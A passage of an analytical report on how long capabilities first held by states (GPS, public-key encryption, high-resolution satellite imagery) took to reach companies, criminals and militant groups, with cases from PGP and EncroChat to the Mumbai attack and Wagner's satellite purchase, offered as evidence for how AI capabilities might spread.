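# How fast state-only capabilities reached non-state groups, and what that suggests for AI

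## What counts as a capability spreading, and how the delay is measured

For part of the twentieth century, only states could photograph a foreign city from orbit or use codes that another state's codebreakers could not read. Armed drones and the more powerful hacking tools came later and began in much the same way. Companies now do most of these things, and criminals and armed groups do some of them. People concerned with artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this history because they want to know how long a dangerous ability of the most advanced AI models would stay with the few organisations that had it first. The record can help them only if a delay of, say, ten years means the same thing in each case, which it often does not.

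### Whose capability, and which one

A *state-only capability* is something that, at a given date, only governments can do, or contractors working for them. A *non-state group* is any actor that is not a government, such as a company, a criminal gang, a militia or a terrorist group. (Frontier AI models, meaning the most capable in existence at a given time, fit this scheme badly, since companies hold them and states do not.)

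"Non-state group" is too broad a category to have a single acquisition date. A company buys openly, with lawyers and bank loans, and usually wants the capability for something legal. A gang has to buy secretly or steal. A militia may get the technology from a government that backs it, in which case the date reflects the sponsor's politics and is very little help in judging how hard the technology is to make or use. If all these groups are pooled, the delay is measured to the earliest date, which is often a company's, and is therefore much too short as an estimate for terrorists.

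How fast a technology spreads depends on the kind of owner, even when nobody is keeping it secret. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) gives the example of copper plating on ships' hulls. The British Navy Board ordered it for its first large warships in 1779, and by 1786 the entire Royal Navy had it. Among merchant ships on the Lloyd's register, 3 percent had it in 1786 and only 18 percent by 1816.

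Whether a capability has spread beyond governments also depends on how the capability is defined. Satellite navigation could mean using the signal, running the satellites, or denying the signal to others, and these abilities have spread to different extents. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites that broadcast precise time signals, and a receiver that picks up at least four satellites can work out where it is. Billions of people use the signal. The satellite navigation systems that Weeden (2025) lists, however, all belong to the United States, Russia, the European Union, China, Japan or India, and none has a private operator. According to Weeden, many American officials in the 1990s thought their country would probably be the only one able to deny the signal to others effectively, but some truck drivers now jam GPS to stop their employers from tracking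 them.

### Possession, effective use and routine use

The *lag* is the time between a state's first working use of a capability and a stated milestone among non-state groups. *First possession* is the earliest known date on which a group had the capability. *Effective use* is the earliest known date on which a group achieved the capability's intended purpose. *Routine use* is the stage at which many groups use the capability without special help. These milestones can be decades apart. Some merchant shipowners had copper hulls within seven years of the navy's order, but most still had none thirty years later.

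GPS shows how much the choice matters and how easily a famous date can mislead. The April 1973 memo that set up the programme included an instruction to designers to consider civil needs, and the Department of Defense announced civil access in 1981. Many histories instead say that civilians got GPS in September 1983, when the Reagan White House promised the system to civil aircraft just after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people aboard. Weeden found no directive behind that promise that changed policy.

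Private use of GPS was under way by 1984, the first year in the research institute RTI's series of economic benefits, which Weeden reproduces. Soldiers were not obviously ahead of private users. The National Air and Space Museum's *The GPS Revolution* reports that the Manpack, one of the first portable receivers for troops in the field, had a production run of only about 1,400 between 1988 and 1993. *The Global Positioning System (GPS)* (Weiss, 2021) recounts that in late 1990, as war with Iraq approached, American troops in the Gulf asked their families to buy commercial satellite navigation receivers in marine supply stores and mail them over. The system became fully operational in 1995. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study for the White House, found that commercial users already "vastly outnumber and outspend" military ones.

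The one remaining difference was that the American military added a random error, called "selective availability", to the public signal so that adversaries could not aim weapons with it. It switched the error off in May 2000, nearly six years before the deadline set in the 1996 policy.

Here is what those dates do to the lag for companies and other civil users, in years:

| Milestone | Counted from the founding memo (1973) | Counted from early portable army sets (1988) | Counted from full operation (1995) |
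|---|---|---|---|
| Private use under way (by 1984) | 11 | −4 | −11 |
| Shop-bought receivers good enough for soldiers (by 1990) | 17 | 2 | −5 |
| Commercial users far outnumber military ones (by 1995) | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| Public signal free of deliberate error (2000) | 27 | 12 | 5 |

The delays in the table range from minus 11 to 27 years, and each is defensible enough to publish. The 1973 column is the weakest because it counts from a memo rather than a working system. Some civilians were using the signal before most soldiers had portable receivers, so the negative delays are more reasonable than they look.

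What counts as "effective use" depends on the purpose. The end of the deliberate error in the public GPS signal in 2000 is a milestone for airlines, but it hardly mattered to builders of crude ballistic missiles. The error was such an obstacle to guiding aircraft that the Department of Transportation set up a programme to cancel it out while the Pentagon was still adding it. For missiles, Pace and colleagues estimated that GPS could improve the accuracy of a Scud by 20 to 25 percent, too little to make an appreciable difference, and that the degraded public signal already gave most of that benefit.

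The table has no row for militias or gangs. In 1995 Pace and colleagues described the threat from hostile use of GPS as "minor at present", but warned that GPS-guided weapons could appear within 12 to 18 months in regions with good civil correction networks. That was a forecast, mostly about foreign states' cruise missiles, so it can't be used as the date when an armed group first planned an attack with a handheld receiver.

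### How capabilities travel

Outsiders may invent a capability independently, sometimes without knowing that a government did so first. They may buy it, as the soldiers' families did, or get it through a leak or theft. A state may also provide it, as with missiles for a friendly militia or the GPS signal, which is free to anyone with a receiver.

Or they may settle for a *functional substitute*, a cheaper system that does part of what the state's system does. A quadcopter that drops a grenade cannot do everything a military drone does, but in a single attack on a trench the difference may not matter much. The truck driver's jammer and differential GPS are also functional substitutes. Civilians used differential GPS to recover much of the accuracy that the Pentagon was withholding. A ground station at a known location measures the error in the signal and broadcasts a correction.

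The route by which a capability spread affects how useful its delay is for predicting the next case. Invention and sale tend to depend on costs and know-how, which change gradually, so one can try to forecast them. A theft depends on a security failure at a particular agency, so the date of the last theft is poor evidence about the date of the next. Supply by a state is a political decision that the state can reverse. Restrictions also work on some routes but not others, since an export licence requirement can block a sale but can't prevent someone from inventing the same thing independently.

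Most arguments about dates are over whether to count substitutes. A capability may have spread years ago if the cheap version counts, but not yet if only the full state capability does. Both answers may be right, so it makes sense to give both dates and label each one.

### Errors in the dates

The first known use of a capability may come well after the first actual use. Records for states are fairly good. Hariri and Wingender drew on about 500 sources, including declassified intelligence reports and arms makers' trade registers. For 95.5 percent of the 5,320 pairs of states and weapons they studied, they could identify the year of adoption or establish that it fell outside their period. For the rest, they had only a range of years, which was shorter than five years in more than half of cases.

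Armed groups keep worse records than states and have reasons to hide what they own. Systematic data on rebel weapons are scarce, according to *Introducing the Rebels' Armament Dataset (RAD)* (Pamp, Mehltretter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset covering 270 groups between 1989 and 2020. The *Rebels' Armament Dataset (RAD) Codebook* (Mehltretter, Thurner and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources as document archives, the literature on each conflict, and searches of Google and the Nexis news database. If nobody wrote about a weapon in its first years with a group, the dataset misses those years and the delay looks longer than it was.

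States hide capabilities too. If an intelligence agency had a capability for a decade before anyone outside found out, the measured delay will be too short. Even a public starting date can be wrong. Hariri and Wingender date armed drones from 1995, when the American Predator entered service, although the Predator was then a surveillance aircraft and carried no missiles until some years later. Finding out late about a non-state group's capability makes the delay look too long, and there is no reason to expect this error to cancel the error in the state's date. The state's date is probably the less reliable of the two for cryptography and software exploits (code that uses a flaw to get into a device), while for drones it is more likely the militia's.

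Another problem is that some capabilities have not spread, such as nuclear and biological weapons of the kind states have built. Their delays have no end date, so they tend to be left out of the average. Suppose four of five capabilities reached non-state groups after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, while the fifth has stayed with states for 60 years so far. The average of the four is 12.5 years. Counting the fifth as 60 years, the shortest its delay can be, raises the average to 22. The median of all five is 15 years however long the fifth takes, so the median is a safer summary as long as fewer than half the cases are still open.

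For their world map, Hariri and Wingender assign a lag of 50 years to every state that has not adopted a weapon, and they cap longer observed lags at 50. They leave the non-adopters out of their statistical analysis. The 50-year figure is arbitrary, and leaving out non-adopters makes adoption look faster than it was, but they explain both choices, so readers can allow for them. They also exclude armed drones and the newest generation of jet fighters from both the map and the analysis, because those are still at an early stage of spreading.

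The choice of cases can shorten the measured lags. The Hariri and Wingender data cover only conventional weapons, and include an improved version of an existing weapon only if widespread use had proved its superiority. That rule is reasonable for a list of landmark arms, but it leaves out improvements that few armies adopted. Histories of cryptography, satellite imagery, drones and exploits have the same weakness, since people write them in good part because those things spread. An average over such cases gives some idea of how long spreading takes when it happens, but not of how likely it is to happen.

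### How long states themselves take

States are a useful comparison for the fifteen-year figure because they have treasuries, can usually buy openly, and in many cases have neighbours they fear. Hariri and Wingender's data cover 29 weapons technologies, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone, in nearly all states from 1816 to 2023. (The journal version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), has 31, with ballistic missiles among the additions.) The adoption date is the first year a weapon is part of a state's armament, not counting prototypes and sample pieces. In the terms used above, that falls somewhere between first possession and routine use.

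Each lag runs from the first adoption anywhere. In 1898, France adopted artillery with an effective recoil mechanism, which spared the crew from re-aiming after every shot. Germany followed in 1904, so its lag is six years. Over the whole period, the leading group (Western Europe, Russia and the United States) had an average lag of between five and ten years. Even these countries lagged because the lead changed hands, with Prussia and then Germany ahead for much of the nineteenth century and the United States for most of the twentieth. Other countries' averages range from just over ten years to the 50-year ceiling. A militia that acquires a weapon fifteen years after the first army did is therefore no slower than many armies.

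The averages include long periods when few states adopted a weapon. In 1848 Prussia issued its soldiers a breech-loading rifle, which they could reload lying down, and for years only a few of its allies copied it. Then Prussia beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 all but a few states had one. Nearly all the adoption came in the last six of those 22 years, after other governments had seen what the rifle could do. More expensive weapons spread more slowly. Recoil artillery, early tanks and the first jet fighters had not reached every state even after 50 years. Hariri and Wingender suspect that cost is one reason, and that small countries relied on allies or remoteness instead.

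Wealth, material power, democracy, being at war and having a neighbour with the weapon were each associated, when considered separately, with a state adopting it four to seven years sooner. When the two researchers compared each country only with itself, two of these associations remained. States adopted about two and a half years sooner if they were at war within ten years of the weapon's first appearance, and about three years sooner if a neighbour had adopted it in that time. These are correlations, and they leave out states that never adopted the weapon. Still, they fit the history of the rifle, and an armed group in the middle of a war has at least as much reason as a state to adopt a weapon quickly.

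Weapons also seem to spread faster than most other technology. Hariri and Wingender report in *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* that since at least 1850, non-Western countries have generally adopted new weapons much sooner than other inventions. In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, they add that countries centuries behind Western Europe in social and economic modernisation are often only decades behind in weapons. Delays measured for weapons may therefore underestimate the delay for a capability whose main buyers are civilians, as the bare hulls of merchant ships suggest. GPS was an exception, since shops in American harbour towns sold receivers that the army could not supply fast enough.

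## Strong cryptography: from secret agencies to every phone

Governments never had a complete monopoly on good ciphers. The one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length, dates from the 1920s, and nobody can break it if its users never reuse a key. But almost no one except governments could afford to get fresh keys to thousands of people. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes an American government service that shipped tons of keys around the world every day, on cards, paper tapes and floppy disks. Banks did the same on a smaller scale, with vetted riders carrying padlocked briefcases. The state-only capability here is therefore strong encryption among large numbers of people, many of whom have never met.

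### How a public key works

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key over a channel that was already safe. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) pointed out that this scales badly because each pair of people needs its own key. A network of n people contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, so 1,000 people would need 499,500 keys.

Public-key encryption makes delivering secret keys unnecessary. Singh compares it to a padlock. The receiver makes one key, keeps it, and leaves hundreds of open padlocks in post offices. Anyone can put a message in a box and snap one of the padlocks shut, but only the receiver can open it. In the mathematical version, the padlock is a number called the public key, which the receiver publishes while keeping the private key secret.

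The first workable scheme, which Clifford Cocks wrote down in 1973, is short enough to try with small numbers:

1. The receiver picks two prime numbers, 5 and 7, keeps them secret and publishes their product, 35.
2. The sender wants to send the number 12. She raises 12 to the power of 35, divides the result by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 3.
3. The receiver uses his two primes to work out two decoding powers, which here are 5 and 3. Three to the power of 5 is 243, which leaves 5 when divided by 7. Three to the power of 3 is 27, which leaves 2 when divided by 5.
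4. The only number below 35 that leaves both those remainders is 12, so that was the message.

An eavesdropper sees the 35 and the 3 and may know the whole method, but needs the two primes to undo it. Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7. If the primes have a hundred digits each, multiplying them is still quick, while recovering them from the product is extremely slow. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, put the eavesdropper's work at roughly the fourth root of the published number. For a 200-digit number, that is a figure of about 50 digits. (Better factoring methods have since brought it down a long way.)

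### Two inventions, a few years apart

Cocks worked for the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The idea came from his colleague James Ellis. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the armed forces in the 1960s were struggling with the number of keys they needed, and that he assumed, like everyone else, that a shared secret was unavoidable. Then he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report that described a way to protect phone calls. The person receiving the call would add noise to the line and subtract it at his own end, so the caller needed no secret. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether the same could work for ordinary coded messages, and he proved in a few minutes that it was possible.

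Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, set out that proof using look-up tables far too large to build, and said he had no practical method. GCHQ had none for almost four years, until Cocks described one in a note dated 20 November 1973. Two months later, Williamson (1974) described a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. According to Singh, each man needed less than an hour to find his method once he had heard of Ellis's idea. Others at the agency had known of the idea for years without finding a method, so knowing that a solution existed was not enough.

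GCHQ kept all of this secret. At Stanford University, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman approached the same problem with commercial uses in mind, including cash dispensers, computer terminals and businesspeople who wanted to talk privately without waiting for a courier. They presented the principle at a conference in June 1976 and in November published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. They had only suggestions for full public-key encryption. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman supplied a working scheme in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*, a memo dated 4 April 1977. The scheme is now known as RSA, after their initials. Ellis describes Cocks's scheme as a special case of RSA.

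The principle took six years and five months to appear publicly, and working encryption took three years and four months. The seven years and three months between Ellis's report and the RSA memo is a less useful measure because it compares an idea with a working method. It is unclear who came up with key agreement first. Williamson wrote down his version on 10 August 1976, two months after Diffie and Hellman's journal had received their manuscript, but Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

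These are gaps between inventions. To measure the true lag, we would need the date of GCHQ's first working use, but Ellis deliberately left applications out of his history. There may have been few to describe, and civilians may well have used public-key cryptography before GCHQ, which invented it. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, Hannigan (2016) said that the high cost of processing had made early development difficult. The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* repeats the writer Steven Levy's account of a 1982 meeting at which Ellis told Diffie, "you did more with it than we did".

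GCHQ disclosed its part only in December 1997. According to Singh, it had been about to do so in 1987, but became cautious again after the memoirs of Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, embarrassed the government. For twenty years, anyone who worked out this gap from public records would have concluded that academics discovered public-key methods first. The starting date could still change, because *Going to War over Prime Numbers* recounts that Admiral Bobby Inman, director of GCHQ's American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), claimed that his agency had discovered these methods in the early seventies.

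Hannigan says the outside inventors worked independently. If so, GCHQ's secrecy held completely but gave it a lead of only three to seven years, because people outside had the same problem and were able to work out the mathematics.

### From a published method to a free program

A published method is of no use to someone who can't program it. Philip Zimmermann, an American software engineer, says in Slashdot's *PGP Turns 30* that before 1991 the average person had essentially no tools for communicating securely over long distances. His program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), gave people one. A friend posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider for peace activists, and Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, dates its release to 6 June 1991, 14 years after the RSA memo. PGP encrypts each message with a fast conventional cipher and uses the slow public-key method only to send the short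 key for that cipher.

Version 2.0 followed in September 1992, in ten foreign languages, and the program kept spreading while Zimmermann was under criminal investigation for letting it leave the country. He recalls that Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the NSA, told him in 2004 that the agency had worried most about the published source code, because many other people would learn from it how to write such software.

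From 1991, anyone with a computer and a connection, including criminals and militants, could use a kind of encryption that had once been secret. The tools changed little over the next ten years. In *PRZ Marks PGP's 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) wrote that PGP was still "just about the only way anyone encrypts their email". Using it took some effort, because both correspondents had to install the program, create keys and check that the public key they received belonged to the other person. Some people with urgent reasons did so, including human rights workers in Guatemala and the Balkans, though these stories come from Zimmermann himself.

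Messaging apps later began handling encryption for their users. With end-to-end encryption, only the phones at either end hold the keys, so the company that carries the messages cannot read them. When an app encrypts messages this way by default, it creates and exchanges the keys itself, and the user may never learn that they exist. WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for all its users in April 2016.

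### Militants write their own software

In 2007 the Global Islamic Media Front, a propaganda group linked to al-Qaeda, released an encryption program called Mujahideen Secrets. The exact date is uncertain. A mailing-list post by Fergie (2007), *Islamic Encryption Software*, relays a 1 January announcement that the release was imminent, and Reuters (2008) dates the release to early 2007. But Terrorism Monitor's *GIMF Develops Defensive and Offensive Software for Jihadi Operations* dates it to July.

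The few months hardly matter, because militants had strong encryption before 2007. According to Terrorism Monitor, the program was meant to replace PGP tools that jihadis had already used and now considered old and unreliable. Militants therefore first got strong encryption at some point between 1991 and the launch of their own program in 2007.

The developers of al-Qaeda's encryption programs repackaged published methods and did not have to invent any mathematics. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2014) examined the programs that al-Qaeda's main media groups were distributing and found no home-made algorithms in them.

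A second edition of Mujahideen Secrets came out in January 2008, and a later plug-in encrypted messages on ordinary chat services such as Google Talk and Yahoo Messenger. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, began leaking documents about the agency's surveillance. SC Media's *Al-Qaeda's new encryption tools following the Snowden leaks* lists three new militant encryption programs released in September, November and December 2013, one of them from the group that became Islamic State.

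Even so, an earlier Recorded Future analysis, from May 2014, found no evidence that al-Qaeda's followers were abandoning American consumer services. Two years later, Hannigan described a shift in terrorism "from bespoke systems to the commodity services we all use".

It is harder to establish when a militant group first used strong cryptography effectively than when it obtained it. Effective use means that a government tried to read the group's messages and failed, and such failures rarely leave a public record.

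### Phones for criminals

Organised criminals left a better record, because police read their messages and took many of the cases to court. EncroChat, a European company, sold modified smartphones that exchanged encrypted messages with one another. According to Europol, the European Union's police agency, a phone cost about €1,000 and a six-month subscription with round-the-clock support cost €1,500, or about €4,000 in total for the first year (quoted in The Hacker News, 2023). CPS-VO's *EncroChat Bust Leads to 6500 Arrests in Three Years* gives a much lower subscription price, $548 for six months, and reports more than 60,000 users.

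The investigation began in 2017 because EncroChat phones kept turning up in operations against organised crime, according to OCCRP's *Encrochat Encrypted Phone Service Busts Result in 6.5K Arrests, €900M Seized* (2023). In early 2020 French and Dutch police got into the system by compromising the service, without having to solve the mathematical problem that protects a public key. That July, Eurojust and Europol (2020) announced that investigators had intercepted millions of messages and read many of them in real time. By June 2023 police had made 6,558 arrests, 197 of them of "high value targets", and seized close to €900 million, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023).

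Police also dismantled Sky ECC, a rival service, in March 2021. Three months later, American and Australian officials revealed that they had been running another rival, ANoM.

The table rounds delays to the nearest year and counts them from Cocks's note, which described the first workable method known inside a government, and from the RSA memo.

| Milestone | Date | Years since Cocks's note (1973) | Years since the RSA memo (1977) |
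|---|---|---|---|
| Working method published | April 1977 | 3 | 0 |
| Free program for anyone with a computer | June 1991 | 18 | 14 |
| Al-Qaeda's supporters issue their own program | Early 2007 | 33 | 30 |
| Default encryption for all WhatsApp users | April 2016 | 42 | 39 |
| EncroChat has tens of thousands of users | Early 2020 | 46 | 43 |

EncroChat comes last in the table, although its customers could have used PGP at any time since 1991. Strictly speaking, they had still not reached routine use, because they were paying for customer support.

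### Ease of use or trust in the supplier

One explanation for the long wait is that encryption was too much trouble to use. The jump in 2016 doesn't prove this, because a default setting turns everyone into a user whether or not effort had held them back. Militants are a better test, because they had strong reasons to make the effort. Schneier's *New al Qaeda Encryption Tool* quotes the announcement of the chat plug-in, which promised it was "easy and quick to use". Its developers evidently thought that awkward software would still put off people in danger of arrest or worse. They also built it to work with chat programs that their readers already had. The drift to consumer apps also fits this explanation.

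EncroChat fits this pattern less well. By 2017 anyone could easily get free encrypted messaging on an ordinary phone, yet tens of thousands of people still paid large sums for an EncroChat phone. They were paying partly for features that WhatsApp lacked, such as having the reseller erase a phone's messages remotely. They were probably also paying to feel that the supplier was on their side.

The other explanation is that militants distrusted American software, and it has some support among them. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, puzzled that any terrorist would choose Mujahideen Secrets over PGP, suggested in *Mujahideen Secrets 2* that perhaps they "simply don't trust anything coming from a U.S. company". The three programs that appeared within six months of Snowden's first leaks also suggest distrust. But if distrust had been decisive, al-Qaeda's followers would have left American services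 after those leaks, and Recorded Future saw no sign that they did. Home-made programs did not end the distrust either, since rumours spread that the militants' own software contained back doors.

Trust seems to explain which tool a group picked better than it explains when encryption became routine. It also led some groups to choose worse tools. A network that sells mainly to criminals is an excellent target for the police, who can expose thousands of its users by breaking into one company. Even carrying one of its phones is a clue, as the origin of the EncroChat investigation shows. Recorded Future made a similar point about militants in 2014, judging that it was probably riskier for them to abandon the products ordinary consumers used than to keep using them.

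Neither difficulty of use nor distrust explains the delay from 1977 to 1991, when ordinary people had hardly any encryption tools to use. Computing was expensive and few people had a network to send messages over. Hannigan credits the internet with making public-key encryption "absolutely essential", and the lack of networks probably delayed PGP more than anything about the users did.

The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that some large criminal operations now use the same apps as everyone else. *WhatsApp chat used to move millions for crime, investigation reveals* (The News International, 2026), relaying a BBC report, describes a 532-member chat called "Traders of Greater Europe", through which hundreds of millions of euros in untracked cash changed hands. Encryption gives a group of that size little protection, because every member's phone holds a readable copy of the conversation and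 a single informer or seized phone can expose it. *EU-backed raid uncovers potential links to trafficking networks on messaging apps* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 40 experts from 20 countries met in Amsterdam in September to study how human traffickers use websites, social media and messaging apps. They looked mostly at recruitment and advertising, which have to reach strangers, so their findings offer little evidence about encryption. These cases also include only groups that investigators found, and criminals who use something more discreet are the least likely to be found.

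## Satellite imagery: from spy satellites to online maps

Unlike encryption software, which anyone with a copy could pass on, satellite pictures mostly come from whoever owns the satellite. For the first twelve years, American and Soviet agencies kept their pictures secret, and the public saw only weather pictures and astronauts' snapshots. The American civilian satellite Landsat 1 ended that secrecy in 1972, but each pixel in its pictures covered about 80 metres of ground, too coarse to show a tank. Outsiders then gained access to finer detail in stages, so the lag depends on how much detail the user needs.

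### What a picture shows

*Ground resolution* is the size of the smallest detail on the ground that a picture shows. An analyst can't tell from a figure in metres whether a missile launcher will be visible. According to SpaceNews, two American intelligence officials formed a team in 1972 that produced a scale based on what people could recognise. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* gives later versions.

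In satellite images with a resolution of 10 metres, an analyst can find a medium-sized port and tell the runways from the taxiways at a large airfield. At 1 metre, the analyst can sort railway wagons by type and identify a Scud missile system in the field. At 30 centimetres, the analyst can pick out individual railway sleepers and the ladders on an electronics van. Reading a lorry's number plate requires a resolution finer than 10 centimetres.

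The table sets the main intelligence satellites beside those whose pictures outsiders could get.

| Year | Intelligence satellites | Civilian and commercial imagery |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Corona returns its first film (about 12 m) | |
| 1963 | Gambit (about 1.2 m) | |
| 1966 | Improved Gambit (officially, better than 0.6 m) | |
| 1972 | | Landsat 1 (80 m) |
| 1976 | First KH-11, which sends digital pictures by radio (resolution secret) | |
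| 1986 | | SPOT 1, a French satellite (10 m) |
| 1987 | | Soviet Union starts selling film pictures abroad (about 5 m) |
| 1999 | | IKONOS, a private American satellite (1 m) |
| 2001 | | QuickBird (0.6 m) |
| 2005 | | Google Earth shows pictures of the whole world free of charge |
| 2014 | | WorldView-3 (0.3 m) |
| 2017 | | Planet, an American company, photographs nearly all land daily (3 to 5 m) |

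At 10-metre resolution, the lag from Corona to SPOT is 26 years. At 1 metre, the lag from Gambit to IKONOS is 36 years. The figure for 30 centimetres is much less certain because the American government has been vague about how sharp its best film was. If its satellites reached 30 centimetres between the improved Gambit and the first KH-11, the lag is 38 to 48 years. American licences caused part of that delay by barring companies from selling most customers anything sharper than 50 centimetres until 2014.

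These comparisons make the commercial satellites look slightly better than they were. Engineers rated film by the smallest spacing at which they could tell two objects apart, whereas companies rate digital cameras by the width of ground that one pixel covers. Separating two objects takes roughly two pixels. SPOT's 10-metre pixels therefore show less detail than Corona's 12-metre film, and the first pictures on sale to match Corona were the Soviet ones of 1987, a lag of 27 years. Matching Gambit's 1.2 metres takes pixels of about 60 centimetres, which QuickBird supplied after 38 years. Film that resolved 30 centimetres would correspond to 15-centimetre pixels, half the size of WorldView-3's. The correction barely changes the first two lags, but it means that the third did not end with WorldView-3.

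### Fresh pictures took longer

Anyone who wants a current picture of a place has to wait for a satellite to pass over, for the picture to reach the ground, and for the supplier to deliver it. Corona was slow at the second step. It dropped its film in a capsule, an aircraft caught the capsule by its parachute, and a laboratory developed the film, so the pictures could be weeks old when analysts saw them. KH-11 cut the delay to minutes or hours by sending its pictures through relay satellites.

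Sending satellite data down by radio was already public knowledge when KH-11 flew in 1976, because Landsat had done it since 1972. But there was only one Landsat at first, and it passed over a given place once every 18 days. IKONOS could return in about three days, unless its owner had more urgent orders. *National security and open source* (2007), an imagery analyst's blog post, still named price and the time needed to collect a new picture as the two limits on a private buyer.

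Taking pictures more often required more satellites, which had to become small and cheap before a company could afford a hundred of them. Planet reached daily coverage in 2017, 41 years after the first KH-11, with pictures sharp enough to show a new factory but not a lorry. Pictures that were both sharp and only hours old became an ordinary commercial product around 2020, about 44 years after the KH-11. Governments kept their lead in speed several years longer than their lead in 1-metre resolution.

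### Insurgents with free maps

Militants started using the pictures about a year after they became free. Google Earth came out in the summer of 2005. GeoCarta's *Iraqi Insurgents Using Google Earth Against American & British Forces* (2005) reported that by December defence experts were warning that Iraqi insurgents could use it to get coordinates for mortar attacks. The Open Source Center, an American intelligence unit that monitored public material, was already following discussions of the program on jihadist forums. The center's *The Google Controversy* dates the first footage of militants using the program to plan attacks, in this case on American targets in Iraq, to 14 July 2006. That was 43 years after Gambit and seven after IKONOS.

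Footage of people planning is good evidence of use, although the Center did not connect it to a particular attack. The Center also listed a failed attack with four car bombs on oil facilities in Yemen that September. Al-Qaeda-linked militants had reportedly planned it with Google Earth, but the Center relied on one Yemeni newspaper for this.

The most famous case came from Basra in southern Iraq. Harding (2007), in *Terrorists 'use Google maps to hit UK troops'*, reported that British soldiers had raided insurgents' homes and found printouts showing tents, lavatory blocks and parked Land Rovers inside British bases. One set showed the headquarters of a 1,000-strong battle group and had the camp's exact longitude and latitude written on the back.

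The printouts are physical evidence, but the account of them comes from army intelligence sources who spoke to a single newspaper. iTnews' *Google Earth used to target British troops* quotes an officer asking, "Who would otherwise have Google Earth imagery of one of our bases?" The same article mentions reports that Basra's markets sold such maps openly, so people other than insurgents may have had them. A post on Military.com, *Google Earth, Insurgents' Friend?* (2007), called the story "a little over-blown". Some insurgents probably did plan attacks with these pictures, but it is unknown whether this made any mortar fire more accurate.

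In Gaza, Khaled Jaabari, a commander in the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, told the Guardian in 2007 that his men took details from Google Earth and checked them against their own maps. Taipei Times (2007), which carried the story, reported that he had an aerial image of the Israeli town of Sderot on his computer. A reporter for Slate later sat beside a rocket maker from the same group while he picked out targets in the program. Two reporters saw the software in use, so there is little reason to doubt that the group used it. But the commander had an obvious interest in sounding precise. The group's home-made rockets had no guidance and could miss by hundreds of metres, so a picture that located a building to within a few metres was of little extra use.

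### Mumbai

The best evidence concerns the attack on Mumbai in November 2008, in which ten gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 166 people. Ajmal Kasab, the only gunman police captured alive, confessed before a magistrate. Alam's judgment for India's Supreme Court, *Mohammed Ajmal Mohammad Amir Kasab @ Abu Mujahid versus State of Maharashtra*, sets out the confession at length. Kasab said that a trainer in Pakistan used Google Earth on a laptop to show him the route from the landing place to the main railway station and on to Malabar Hill, a wealthy district.

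Indian police could not investigate in Pakistan to check the prisoner's confession, but independent evidence also points to Google Earth. The British agency GCHQ had been watching the online activity of Zarrar Shah, Lashkar's technology chief. ProPublica reports that a secret GCHQ document described the capture of information on targets that Shah had identified with Google Earth.

How much Google Earth contributed is less certain. The trainers also used a CD and hand-drawn maps, and a Pakistani-American scout, David Headley, had visited the targets and supplied videos. In its official questions about India's case, which Dawn printed, Pakistan objected that Google Earth has no details of security systems, entrances or interiors. That is true, and the gunmen spent most of the three days inside buildings, where a spy satellite would have been little more use to them. The satellite pictures served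 them more as a street map than as a substitute for a spy satellite.

### Wagner buys two satellites

These groups all used old pictures that someone else had chosen to publish. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, went much further. In November 2022 it bought two high-resolution satellites already in orbit from the firm Beijing Yunze, according to a contract obtained by Agence France-Presse (AFP) and described by Space War. The satellites came from Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company that runs a large constellation called Jilin-1.

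Meduza's *One month before Prigozhin's mutiny, Wagner Group reportedly used proxy company* (2023) gives the price of the two satellites as 235 million yuan, or just over $30 million, and names the buyer as Nika-Fruit, a food company that belonged to Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine war*, the contract also let Wagner bid for pictures from the rest of the constellation, about 100 satellites at the time of the report. That access probably mattered more than the two satellites, since two can't watch one place for long.

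There is good evidence for the purchase, since reporters saw a signed document that identifies each satellite, and the American government sanctioned Beijing Yunze in February 2023, months before AFP published. How Wagner used the images is poorly documented. One unnamed European security source told AFP that they helped Wagner's operations in Africa and its mutiny of June 2023, when Prigozhin's men marched towards Moscow. If the images did help the mutiny, Wagner was buying something that the Russian army, which has its own spy satellites, would never have given it.

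### The Houthi allegation

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. Old satellite images are useless for targeting moving ships, because a ship making 15 knots covers 28 kilometres in an hour and nearly 670 in a day. With a new image every ten minutes, the ship would be less than 5 kilometres from its last known position. The Maritime Executive described ten-minute updates as feasible for a constellation like Chang Guang's, which had about 100 small satellites in 2024 and plans for 300.

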